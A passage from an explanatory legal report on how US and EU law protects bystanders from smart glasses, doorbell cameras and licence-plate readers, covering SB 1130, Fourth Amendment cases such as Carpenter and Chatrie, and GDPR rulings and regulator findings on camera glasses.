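The presumption of consent could leave Ana worse off. In states where everyone must agree to a recording, a person who knows about it and keeps talking has probably agreed. A compulsory light would give every wearer this defence, including against people who never saw the light. Takhshid concedes that notice can't be true consent to whatever the device later does with the data. Legislators could avoid the problem by requiring the signal without treating silence as agreement.

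California's legislature passed SB 1130, a bill by State Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes that would have required a bystander signal, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses* (Austin, 2026). The table compares the bill with rules elsewhere.

| Rule | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1130 | From 2028, a prominent light, sound or other signal on wearable recorders; explicit consent to record people in private areas of businesses | Vetoed, September 2026 |
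| Pennsylvania, House bill | A visible recording indicator; no use of a non-user's biometric data to identify her | Through a House committee, October 2026 |
| Louisiana, smart-glasses law | Wearers tell the people they are talking to that they are recording or transcribing, with some exceptions | Enacted, 2026 |
| South Korea, phone-camera standard | A shutter sound that the owner can't silence in the settings | In use since 2004 |
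| Germany, ban on disguised devices | No devices that pass for everyday objects and are meant for secret recording | In force |

SB 1130's consent rule was narrow. Consumer Reports understood the private areas of a business to mean places such as restrooms, changing rooms and medical examination rooms. On that reading, the rule would cover the room where Ana sees her doctor, but not the pavement and probably not the pub. Business groups led by TechNet, a technology trade association, asked about a patient in a waiting room who films a family card game and catches a stranger in the background. The bill was unclear on this, although breaking the rule could have meant up to a year in jail.

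Newsom agreed that invasive uses of the technology "demand a legislative response". According to Sataua, Newsom objected that the bill could cover smartwatches and other common devices and that it duplicated existing law. The first objection has some merit. The version the Assembly committee analysed in July covered anything worn on the body that could record or could send data to another device, which includes a waiter's headset, as the business groups pointed out. But a new bill that excluded all watches would also exclude Siri Recap, for which Apple lists no signal to people nearby.

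Punishing wearers for disabling a recording light would only partly duplicate existing California law. The state's recording statute protects conversations but doesn't cover images without sound. The law against secretly filming people in places like changing rooms applies only if the camera is concealed and the victim may be at least partly undressed, and Consumer Reports doubted that glasses worn in plain view count as concealed. Neither law punishes a wearer for disabling a light.

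The ban on disabling the recording light was the least disputed part of the bill, but the veto blocked it along with the rest. The business groups accepted that people who make, sell or use tools to disable the light should be liable, but only if they act knowingly. In *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, written for a think tank that opposes special rules for glasses, Ambrose (2026) suggests treating these tools like the covers that drivers use to hide their licence plates from toll cameras.

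Ambrose also argues that anyone determined to film strangers could livestream from a phone, which has no warning light. That is true, but people can usually see when someone is holding one up. His stronger point concerns blind and low-vision wearers, who ask their glasses to identify objects and warn them of hazards. If a blind woman needed explicit consent from everyone in a clinic's changing area, she might have to take her glasses off. In July the bill exempted only hearing and communication aids, but the final version also exempted people who need a device for daily life because of a disability. The exemption is easy to justify, though other people in the changing area could not tell whether it applied.

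Undercover reporters have a different objection, because they can't use a recorder that alerts the people being recorded. Under SB 1130, filming a public official in a public place was not in itself an offence, but the bill's sales rule would probably have covered the button cameras that undercover reporters wear. The Ninth Circuit upheld Oregon's requirement to tell people they are being recorded partly because reporters could still record openly, and California could have made the same argument for its rule.

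In June, *New Proposed Law Aims To Put A Recording Light* (Littlechild, 2026) described Pennsylvania's House Bill 2603 as a plan for a light on all smart glasses, with fines for retailers. The version that a House committee advanced in October would go further by also forbidding devices to use biometric data to identify anyone but their users, which would protect a bystander even if she never saw the light. Louisiana's duty extends to transcribing, so a wearer can't avoid it by keeping only text, but it applies to smart glasses and not to watches.

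South Korea's shutter-sound rule is an industry standard, not a statute. A shutter sound is easier to notice than a light because people can hear it behind them. But a phone bought abroad or a silent camera app can get around the rule, and a click suits a photograph better than continuous recording. Germany instead bans disguised recording devices, and in 2017 its telecommunications regulator applied the ban to Cayla, a talking doll with a concealed microphone. A maker of camera glasses can argue that a device with a recording light isn't secret, but that depends on the light being effective, and most participants in the Chinese survey thought the light inadequate.

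### What a perfect light would leave out

Suppose every device near Ana had a light that its wearer could not disable and that she always saw and understood. If 10% of people wore recorders, she would see five lights on average among the fifty people around her in the pub. She would know that five devices were recording, but not whether any of them sent her words to a company, whether that company used her words to train AI models, or whether two of the devices sent data to the same system.

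The American smart-home survey suggests that people care most about these facts. Its five recipients and seven purposes make 35 combinations, too many for the coloured ring to distinguish with three colours. A message to Ana's phone could carry more detail. The interviewees for *Mind the Gap* thought that alerts sent from glasses to nearby phones would protect privacy better than any light or sound, but rated them the least socially acceptable kind of alert. One expected phone makers to block them.

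Even a detailed message could describe only what the operator planned at the time of recording. Ring subscribers can choose to keep clips for up to 180 days, so a search in December can include a clip of Ana from July. A light on the doorbell would have accurately shown her in July that the camera was recording, but not that the clip would be searched in December.

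## Is combining many observations a search in its own right?

A detective with access to enough of Ring's stored clips could reconstruct Ana's walk months later. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable government searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to search. Looking at what a person shows to everyone isn't a search, and each of the twenty clips shows Ana on a public pavement. But under the mosaic theory, many observations that are each lawful can together amount to a search.

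### A month of driving

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police used a hidden radio beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not a search, because anyone on the road could have seen the car. The Court added that different principles might apply if police ever became able to watch any citizen around the clock.

Two decades later, police put a GPS tracker on a car used by Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner they suspected of dealing drugs, and recorded its movements for 28 days. The federal appeals court in Washington applied the mosaic theory to this tracking in *United States v. Maynard* (2010). The judges reasoned that a stranger might see any one of Jones's trips but practically nobody would see all of them, and that a month of trips reveals habits that no single trip does.

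The Supreme Court agreed that this was a search in *United States v. Jones* (2012), but on the narrower ground that the police had trespassed on the car. In separate opinions, five justices went further. Samuel Alito, writing for four of them, thought long-term tracking was a search in most investigations, because until recently police rarely had the resources to follow anyone for weeks. He did not say how long tracking had to last to count as long-term, only that four weeks was too much. Sonia Sotomayor thought even short-term tracking could expose a trip to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic.

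In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a majority adopted much of this reasoning. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained phone company records of the masts that Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The records located him about 101 times a day, to within an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles. The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, because people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements", including those in public. It left open whether a shorter period would count, and said it was not questioning ordinary tools such as security cameras, which makes *Carpenter* harder to apply to doorbell cameras.

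### Baltimore's planes

The court decision closest to Ana's situation concerns aerial surveillance in Baltimore. In 2020 the city's police hired a company to fly camera planes over the city for at least 40 hours a week. The cameras took a picture every second and covered about 90% of the city, but people appeared only as dots. Analysts followed the dots to and from the scenes of shootings and robberies, then used street cameras and licence-plate readers to identify the people. The company kept the pictures for 45 days.

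In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit held by eight votes to seven that police needed a warrant to use these pictures. The city argued that the planes lost track of everyone at night. The majority answered that people have routines, so police could often tell whose dot it was from where it started and ended the day. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson dissented, arguing that the programme recorded only short stretches of public movement and that the court was stopping a city with a very high murder rate from trying to reduce it. Baltimore had ended the programme before the ruling.

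Although no single picture identified anyone, the majority found that a search had occurred because police could combine the pictures with other records. The ruling helps Ana, but it binds courts only in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas.

### From a circle to three names

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) arose from a robbery on 20 May 2019, when a man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. He had seemed to be talking on a phone as he approached, and police had few other leads.

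They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to report which phones were inside a given area at a given time. It was directed at Google's Location History, an optional service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres, and could even estimate which floor it was on. Police and Google followed three steps:

1. Google listed the phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union in the hour around the robbery, without their owners' names. There were 19.
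2. Police chose nine of them, and Google supplied those phones' movements over two hours, including outside the circle.
3. Police chose three of the nine, and Google gave them the names, email addresses and phone numbers.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area immediately afterwards. The warrant gave police very little guidance on how to choose among the phones. According to Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's concurrence, officers first asked for the fuller data on all 19 phones and accepted fewer only because Google insisted. Data from three of the nine phones showed trips to or from homes, a school and a hospital.

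On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that police conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's location data. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six. She found the case for a search stronger than in *Carpenter* because Location History was more precise and recorded a typical user's location 720 times a day.

The government argued that two hours was too short to matter. Kagan replied that two hours could include a visit to a clinic or a political rally, and that the Court had never treated the Fourth Amendment as starting only when an intrusion "goes too far". She also asked how a time limit would work, and whether police allowed six hours of data without a warrant could request the morning and then, after a half-hour gap, the afternoon.

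### Why tapping "agree" did not count

The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court established it in the 1970s in cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers. The government said that Chatrie had switched on Location History and that about two-thirds of Google's accountholders did not use it.

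Kagan first noted that Google repeatedly asked users to switch the service on and told Android users that their devices might not "work correctly" otherwise. Google did not explain in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their locations, or that police might get the records. She concluded that users had not shared their movements in any ordinary sense.

Kagan's broader reason applies even to a well-informed user. Almost everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email or saving a photograph, requires them to switch something on. If each of those choices gave up constitutional protection, little on a phone would be protected. She also did not want protection to depend on a service's popularity. The government's lawyer had suggested that the case would be much closer if 80% of accountholders used Location History, and Kagan asked what would happen to users if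 a popular feature later became less popular.

For people who carry phones, the ruling removes much of the legal force of tapping to agree, at least against the police. It does not stop Google from relying on the same tap to use the data itself.

### What the Court left undecided

The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, but sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to consider whether each of the three steps had enough justification and described its targets precisely enough. Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the last two steps failed. A former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have since urged the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*.

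Chatrie may gain nothing either way. Courts normally admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a warrant, even if the warrant is defective. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that this good-faith exception will almost certainly apply to him.

One of Alito's main objections in dissent was that the majority had issued an advisory opinion about a procedure that no longer existed. In July 2025, Google had moved Location History from its own servers to users' phones, and it now says it can't answer geofence warrants for that data. Alito is right about Google's change, but the ruling still matters for other companies. The UNC School of Government gives the example of Starbucks, whose apps collect precise locations and whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long the company keeps them.

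On the merits, Alito thought that two hours of location data centred on a public place revealed far less than the records in *Carpenter*, and that Chatrie had chosen to share his data. He also doubted that the majority could explain why bank records, which can reveal donations and medical visits, remain unprotected. Clarence Thomas joined only Alito's argument that the Court should not have decided the case. Amy Coney Barrett joined most of Alito's reasoning on the merits, adding that she did not dispute *Carpenter*.

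### The trouble with a threshold

*Chatrie* helps people whose data police obtain in small amounts, but it is hard to reconcile with the mosaic theory. If many lawful observations can add up to a search, there must be a number at which they become one, and Kagan refused to look for such a number. She wrote that surveillance either is or is not a search from the start, whatever it turns up.

The two ideas are easier to reconcile if the size of the whole database matters more than the amount police take from it. Kagan leaned towards this when she wrote that a short time limit means little if officials can select any few hours from an "all-encompassing database". On that reading, a detective who asked Ring's software to find Ana across a whole city would be conducting a search even if it returned only one clip, while a detective who learned more by knocking on twenty doors and collecting twenty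 clips would not.

The reason for this result is that knocking on doors takes an afternoon, so police will do it only when they care about the answer, while software can run the same search on everybody. The rule resembles the capability test that some California judges apply to AI vendors.

Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor, argues in Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* (2026) that the coherent choices for licence-plate cameras are to treat their use as always a search or, on public roads, never one. If the answer depended on the number of cameras, police could stay just below the limit. If it depended on combining data from different cameras, courts would have to decide which combinations count, even though detectives are supposed to connect facts.

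### Licence-plate cameras

Courts are now considering these problems in cases about automated licence-plate readers, many of them made by Flock Safety, which cancelled its partnership with Ring. Police in Norfolk, Virginia, use 176 Flock cameras in 75 clusters. Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington sued the city with help from the Institute for Justice (2025), a nonprofit law firm. A judge initially let the case proceed because a reasonable person could believe that the system violated society's expectations of privacy.

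The city won in January 2026. According to the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), the court found that the cameras did not capture the whole of anyone's movements. WHRO (2026) quotes the judge as answering "not today" to the question of whether they had become too intrusive. Norfolk's cameras had photographed Schmidt's car 475 times in four and a half months, or about three and a half times a day. That is a small fraction of Google's 720, but it is probably enough to show when he usually leaves for work.

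The plaintiffs have appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which decided the Baltimore case and will now also have to consider *Chatrie*. In a brief supporting them, EPIC (2026), a privacy nonprofit, argues that police learn even more by combining plate records with other data. No decision had appeared by early December 2026.

Drivers won their clearest victory in *United States v. Kyle*, decided in Oklahoma on 1 October 2026. A Tulsa County deputy saw a car with California plates, looked it up in Flock's database, and received more than 50 records of its movements over a month. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) reports that he entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons before he had seen any violation. Judge Sara Hill ruled that the lookup was an unconstitutional search and excluded the evidence gathered after it. She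 acknowledged that nearly every other court had ruled the other way, including three federal courts in Oklahoma (Constantin, *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional*, 2026).

Other judges have looked at how little information the police received. In September, a federal court in Los Angeles found no search in *United States v. Riley*, where police investigating two kidnappings had obtained a few photographs of the suspect's car from two cities' cameras. Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026) quotes the court's finding that officers could not have recreated the suspect's complete routes. That finding fits *Chatrie* because it concerns what the system could do. The court's emphasis on the number of photographs fits less well, since Kagan said that the quantity of information does not decide whether there was a search.

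In late November a federal judge in Alabama, Bill Lewis, also found no search. Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, reports that Lewis was not persuaded by Hill's reasoning and refused to speculate about what Flock might become. Refusing to speculate is a sensible way to treat evidence in one trial, but it lets a network grow until somebody brings a new case.

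Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, argues that the recent decisions point towards requiring a warrant, but the police have still won far more cases than they have lost. The Fifth Circuit ruled for them in March, before *Chatrie*, with Judge Jerry Smith (2026) writing that using a plate reader "did not constitute a search". Runnels (2026), in *Texas robbery conviction challenged over Flock camera search*, describes a new challenge in the same court. The Eleventh Circuit heard another case in July, in which Georgia and 15 other states support the government.

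A warrant rule would have exceptions. In May 2025, Texas authorities searched 83,000 license plate cameras across the country for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The sheriff told 404 Media that her family feared she would bleed to death. *Chatrie* leaves room for warrantless searches in emergencies, so if his account was accurate, a court might have allowed this search even under Hill's reasoning.

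### Ana in other people's recordings

During Ana's walk, the doorbells would track her more closely than Google tracked Chatrie, recording her about twice a minute and placing her within a few metres. But they can't follow her indoors or down a street without cameras, while a phone stays with its owner. *Chatrie* distinguished the beeper in *Knotts* partly because phones go into homes and doctors' offices. The doorbells show Ana entering the clinic but not where she went inside it.

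Ana also has a weaker personal claim to the footage than Chatrie had to his location data. Kagan compared Location History to a journal, since users look things up in it and can edit it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, would have treated it as Chatrie's property. The neighbour, not Ana, can edit or delete his clip of her. *Chatrie* may therefore protect the neighbour if police demand his clips from Amazon without a warrant, but give Ana no right to object to police obtaining footage of her. Defendants generally can't have evidence excluded because police violated someone else's rights, as Alito noted about a church inside the geofence.

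Ana's best answer is that Carpenter didn't own his phone company's records and had probably never seen them, and the people of Baltimore didn't own the aerial pictures. Both rulings protected people against what the data revealed about their movements, and in *Chatrie* the court treated personal ownership as an additional reason for protection, not a requirement. Ana also never handed anything to Ring, so the third-party doctrine hardly applies to her. To overcome the older rule about public places, she would have to persuade a judge that the pool reveals much more than a passer-by could see.

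Police could expose her without naming her in the request, by asking an operator for everyone who entered the clinic on a certain afternoon, much as they asked Google who was near the credit union. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) expects disputes over whether *Chatrie* covers similar requests, such as running a face through a company's database. State courts already disagree about whether police need a warrant to learn who typed a particular phrase into a search engine. Colorado's highest court required one and Pennsylvania's did not.

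### Clips that police are given or buy

Most of this law does not apply when a private owner hands over data voluntarily. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so a homeowner who searches her own clips and takes one to the police has not violated it. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply to the employees' own search, however intrusive it was.

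The neighbours who sent videos to the Providence police were in a similar position. They were free to ignore the request, so it is hard to argue that they acted on the government's behalf. Ana could still argue that the police conducted a search when they combined the clips. The Baltimore majority might accept that argument, but a court would be taking a new step if it treated freely given videos this way.

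The argument is stronger if a company searches on behalf of the police, because a private body can become the government's agent. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the Tenth Circuit held that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit, was subject to the Fourth Amendment when it opened a man's emails. Pacific Legal Foundation's *A can of spray paint is not an argument* makes the same claim about Flock, because cities hire it to run cameras for their police. Ring works for homeowners, so its ordinary searches for lost dogs would not make it a government agent. If it searched the whole street for Ana at a detective's request, it would look much more like one.

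Governments can also buy data. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for phone-location data bought from commercial brokers. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether such purchases need a warrant, and wording in *Chatrie* supports both sides. Kagan wrote in her introduction that police intrude on a person's privacy when they "demand" location records, which suggests compulsion. Elsewhere she wrote that they conduct a search when they "acquire" the records, which would include buying them. She also rejected the idea that companies may freely give phone users' private information to the government. If lower courts follow the narrower wording, an agency could buy records that it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain.

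## How does European law protect bystanders without their consent?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any information about an identifiable person. Unlike the Fourth Amendment, it binds companies and private people as well as public bodies. Most of its duties fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data. Both a company like Meta and a man with a camera over his front door can be controllers.

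Every controller needs a legal ground to process personal data, and consent is only one of six. The others are a contract with the person whose data is processed, a legal obligation, somebody's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the controller or someone else, unless the person's own interests outweigh them. A shopkeeper with a security camera ordinarily relies on legitimate interests and doesn't need the consent of the people he films. He must still tell them about the camera, collect no more footage than he needs, delete it when he no longer needs it, and answer anyone who asks to see or erase their pictures.

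### A camera aimed at the footpath

The GDPR doesn't apply to people engaged in a purely personal or household activity, such as filming a child's birthday party. The leading case on the limits of this exemption is *Case C-212/13 Ryneš* (2014), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. After years of attacks on his family's Czech home, František Ryneš fixed a camera under the eaves. It filmed his own entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. In October 2007 somebody broke a window with a catapult, and the recording led to two suspects. One of them questioned whether the camera was legal, and the Czech data-protection office found that it wasn't.

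The CJEU held that the household exemption did not cover Ryneš. Mondaq's *All quiet on the home front* explains that filming even part of a public space is enough to lose the exemption. But the law could still take account of his interest in protecting his family and property, according to the CJEU's press release, *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (2014), and the judges did not say he had to take the camera down. The case concerned an older directive, but the GDPR has the same exemption.

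Even where the household exemption applies, it covers only the private person. If Ana's friend keeps notes of their dinner for herself, the GDPR probably doesn't apply to her, but it still applies to a company that supplies the means of processing those notes.

Smart glasses are harder to classify than a fixed camera because people wear them both at home and in public. *Smart glasses* (2026), a compendium published in June 2026 by the G7 data-protection authorities and led by France's CNIL, notes that the household exemption generally ends when a wearer posts recordings publicly. Hamburg's authority goes further and compares a commuter wearing the glasses to the operator of a body camera. The law firm Noerr's *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces* (2026) suggests that German regulators are too strict, noting that Hamburg has ended the automatic blurring of houses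 on Google Street View, which regulators thought necessary 15 years ago.

### Weighing interests instead of asking

A controller that relies on legitimate interests must have a genuine interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must show that the interests of the people filmed don't outweigh it. What those people reasonably expect counts in that balance. Ryneš had a strong interest in finding out who was breaking his windows, but he may not have needed pictures of the house opposite. Scheja & Partners' *Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2026) describes a questionnaire, published by Hamburg in January, that takes controllers through these steps and helps them document their reasoning.

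On a busy street, the test has an advantage over consent because the controller must consider everyone who might walk past, including people who never notice the camera. Someone who disagrees with the result can object on grounds relating to her own situation. The controller must then stop using her data unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.

The GDPR also limits secondary use, which contextual integrity doesn't fully cover. A controller that collected data for one purpose may normally use them for another only if the two are compatible, which depends on how closely they are connected, how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect the person. The G7 compendium applies this rule to companies that want to improve AI models with recordings from glasses. Since the wearer didn't make the recording for that purpose, the company needs to check that it has a legal ground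 for the new use.

A controller must assess the risks in writing before it systematically monitors a public area on a large scale. If it can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the data-protection authority before it starts. A single doorbell camera is unlikely to count as large-scale monitoring, but a system that searched a city's doorbell cameras almost certainly would.

### Ticket inspectors with cameras

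Stockholm's public transport company, Storstockholms Lokaltrafik, began equipping ticket inspectors with body cameras in December 2018. The cameras recorded continuously and overwrote footage after one minute unless somebody saved it, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU delivers preliminary ruling on obligation to provide information* (2026). Sweden's data-protection authority fined the company 16 million kronor in June 2021 for several breaches, according to PPC Land's *Body cameras require immediate disclosure under GDPR, EU court rules*. One breach was giving passengers too little information.

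The company argued that it had collected the data indirectly. A controller that gets data from another source has up to a month to inform the person, and need not inform her individually if that would take disproportionate effort. If it collects the data directly from her, it must inform her at once, and the exception for disproportionate effort does not apply. In 2014 the CJEU had suggested that the rules on indirect collection might help Ryneš.

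In December 2025 the CJEU ruled against the transport company, holding that the rules on direct collection govern body cameras (*Case C-422/24, Storstockholms Lokaltrafik*, 2026). Observing people counts as collecting data directly from them, even if they do nothing and don't know they are being observed. *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport* (Pingen, 2025) describes the judges' concern that the looser rules on indirect collection would weaken transparency.

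*GDPR* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the case, explains that a warning sign may give the most important facts, with the rest somewhere easy to reach. An inspector therefore does not have to read out a privacy policy. The full list includes who the controller is, why it is filming, who will receive the data and how long it will keep them, none of which a blinking light conveys.

### Regulators on camera glasses

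Hamburg's authority relied on the body-camera ruling in a report on Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, published on 10 September 2026. Its staff took a pair apart and monitored the phone app's traffic. They found that the recording light is essentially invisible outdoors or in sunlight, and that only people close by and looking almost straight at the frame can regularly see it. When the wearer asks Meta's assistant about their surroundings, the light glows faintly on the first-generation glasses and stays off on the second-generation ones.

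Nicolaus (2026) points out in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen* that the data protection authority did not specify the distances and angles it had tested. This makes its finding difficult to check. Germany's Federal Network Agency, which enforces the ban on disguised recording devices, disagrees with the finding. It considers the light visible enough and has declined to ban the glasses (Reuter, 2026, *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*).

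PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026) details legal conclusions stricter than anything in American law. The regulator treats the wearer as a controller, separately from Meta. Consent would be valid only if the wearer announced the recording, wore a sign or otherwise made sure that people understood what would happen to it. Legitimate interests usually fail as a legal basis too, because the glasses film more covertly than a raised phone. The regulator may allow an exception for blind and low-vision wearers, whose cane or guide dog often shows others why they wear the glasses, but it wants each case judged separately.

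The Hamburg authority was even more critical of AI training, and found no realistic legal ground for using bystanders' data to do it. It thinks a wearer who leaves Meta's training option on can no longer claim the household exemption, because her pictures then serve a global company's purposes. Meta lets bystanders object, but the process is more cumbersome than the wearer's opt-out and doesn't apply to data already collected.

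In May 2025, a court in Cologne allowed Meta to train AI on adult users' public posts on the basis of legitimate interests. Hamburg distinguishes that case because those users had accounts, were told about the training and could opt out beforehand. The distinction is persuasive because a bystander on a tram receives no such information and cannot opt out beforehand.

Other regulators have mostly asked questions or given advice. In September 2021 the Irish and Italian authorities said that Facebook had not shown with thorough field tests that the light on its first Ray-Ban glasses gave people effective notice. The Irish authority asked the company to show that it did and to run a public information campaign. Five years later, the G7 compendium repeats the concern about missing field tests. France's CNIL advises wearers to tell people nearby when the device is active, to switch it off wherever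 phones are forbidden, and to get explicit consent before publishing anyone's picture. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its Information Commissioner's Office made inquiries with Meta after the Swedish reports about workers in Kenya, according to *Meta Faces UK And US Investigations Over AI Smart Glasses Privacy Concerns*.

Public opinion gives some support to Hamburg's view of what people reasonably expect. *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026) reports a representative survey for Bitkom, the German technology industry association. In it, 76% did not want other people's glasses to record them and 82% thought a clearly visible recording signal important, though 43% had used such glasses or would like to. Bitkom's members sell this technology, so it had little reason to exaggerate the objections.

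### When the device owner and the operator are both responsible

Fashion ID, a German online clothes shop, put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent data about every visitor to Facebook, including people who had no Facebook account and never clicked it. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the CJEU held that the shop and Facebook were jointly responsible for collecting and transmitting the data, because the shop had knowingly installed the button and gained publicity from it. The shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. It had to inform visitors because it dealt with them first. Each company also needed its own legitimate interest.

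Hamburg cites this case when it treats the wearer and Meta as joint controllers of training data. Much like the shop, a doorbell owner who deliberately joined a neighbourhood search would share responsibility for filming Ana and passing the clip to the search, but not for the operator's later decision to link it to nineteen others.

An owner who has never opened the settings menu has a better defence. The judges in *Fashion ID* stressed that the shop knew what the button did, and if the operator switches a feature on by default, that decision may be the operator's alone. This would be fair to homeowners and would put the duties on the company that designed the search. But Ana would then have to deal with a company that has no one on the street to put up a sign.

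### Are unlinked fragments personal data?

The operator of a pool might argue that it holds nothing about Ana, only twenty clips of a woman in a grey coat. The CJEU considered a similar argument in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that winds up failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive the comments.

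According to the CJEU's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), coded data may be personal for the agency that holds the key but not for a recipient that can't identify anybody. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that the test takes account of all the means somebody is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. In *EDPS v SRB*, the agency still had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their data, because the duty to inform depends on what the controller could identify when it collected the data.

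This helps an operator less than it might seem to. *Ryneš* established that a recognisable face is personal data. Even without faces, an operator that holds the addresses of twenty doorbells and has software to link their clips has means of identifying Ana that no single neighbour has. Data can also become personal when somebody passes them to a recipient who can identify the person, so fragments that look harmless may become personal data when they enter the pool.

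The argument is stronger when an operator can't read the data it holds. Apple can't decrypt the locations in Find My reports, so those locations may not be personal data for Apple, though the IP addresses and times that arrive with them could well be.

### Faces, health and the AI Act

The GDPR forbids processing some kinds of data, including health data and biometric data used to identify somebody, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions, so an operator would have great difficulty lawfully linking Ana's clips by her face. The GDPR's definition of biometric data, unlike the Illinois act's, includes behaviour, so it would cover her gait. Software that followed only her coat would probably fall outside the definition.

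The CJEU also protects sensitive facts that can be inferred from other data. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of a person's partner online is processing sensitive data, because readers can deduce sexual orientation from it. By that reasoning, a record that Ana visits a clinic every second Thursday would be health data, though no clip shows an illness. Applying this reasoning to every camera opposite a hospital would be unworkable, and courts haven't settled its limits.

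Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. The ban covers the method Clearview used and applies whether or not the people pictured consent. It is less clear whether it would stop an operator from building a database out of its own customers' doorbell clips, since the operator could say it wasn't scraping anything.

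From the same date the Act has banned police from identifying people remotely and in real time in public places. The exceptions are finding victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. Police can still search stored footage for a face, but the Act treats that as a high-risk use and generally requires approval within 48 hours from a judge or another authority whose decision is binding. The rules for high-risk uses were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, a detective looking for Ana in last week's clips has to rely on other law.

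### Twenty cameras on a European street

If Ana took her walk in Hamburg, all twenty neighbours whose doorbells filmed the pavement would be controllers. Most could probably justify a camera that covered the doorstep and a strip of pavement, but few could justify one that recorded sound or the whole width of the street.

Each of the twenty doorbells would need a sign, but Ana might be recorded before she can read it. If a doorbell starts recording her at ten metres and she can read its sign only from three, it films her for about five seconds before she learns who is responsible. She would still learn more from the signs than she would in America, including where to send an objection. But she would have to send twenty objections, and the neighbours would need to know when she passed and what she looked like to find her clips.

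Storage limits would help Ana without her having to send any letters. Under guidance from the EU's data-protection authorities, anyone who keeps security footage for more than 72 hours needs a stronger justification. If every neighbour deleted clips after three days, their combined footage would never include two of her fortnightly visits at once. If they kept clips for the 180 days that Ring allows subscribers, it could include a dozen, enough to show the pattern.

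An operator searching these clips for dogs would need to show that the search was compatible with guarding a front door, or find another legal ground. It might succeed if the software ignored people and kept nothing. Linking Ana's sightings into a route would be far harder to defend, because the operator has no relationship with her and the result could reveal her health. The operator might also argue that it obtained the clips from the owners and therefore qualifies for the looser notice rules that Stockholm's transport company failed to get. A court that treated the operator as jointly responsible for the filming should reject that argument.

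### Enforcement and its limits

Enforcing these rules depends on somebody finding out that a controller has broken them. Ryneš came to the authority's attention because a suspected vandal complained. Europe's regulators can't inspect every doorbell and pair of glasses, and fining one commuter would do little about the others. Jakub Zientala, a consultant quoted in *Do Smart Glasses Need Tougher Privacy Safeguards?* (Carey, 2026), says that authorities work nationally while people carry the devices across borders. Hamburg's authority has a particular problem with Meta, because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin and the Irish authority takes the lead on cases that affect several countries.

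A bystander's own rights are hard to use. As the G7 compendium acknowledges, she can't ask for a copy of a recording she doesn't know about. She also can't object to a wearer whose name she never learned. If she discovers a recording, she can claim compensation, but she must prove that she suffered damage, which the Illinois act doesn't require.

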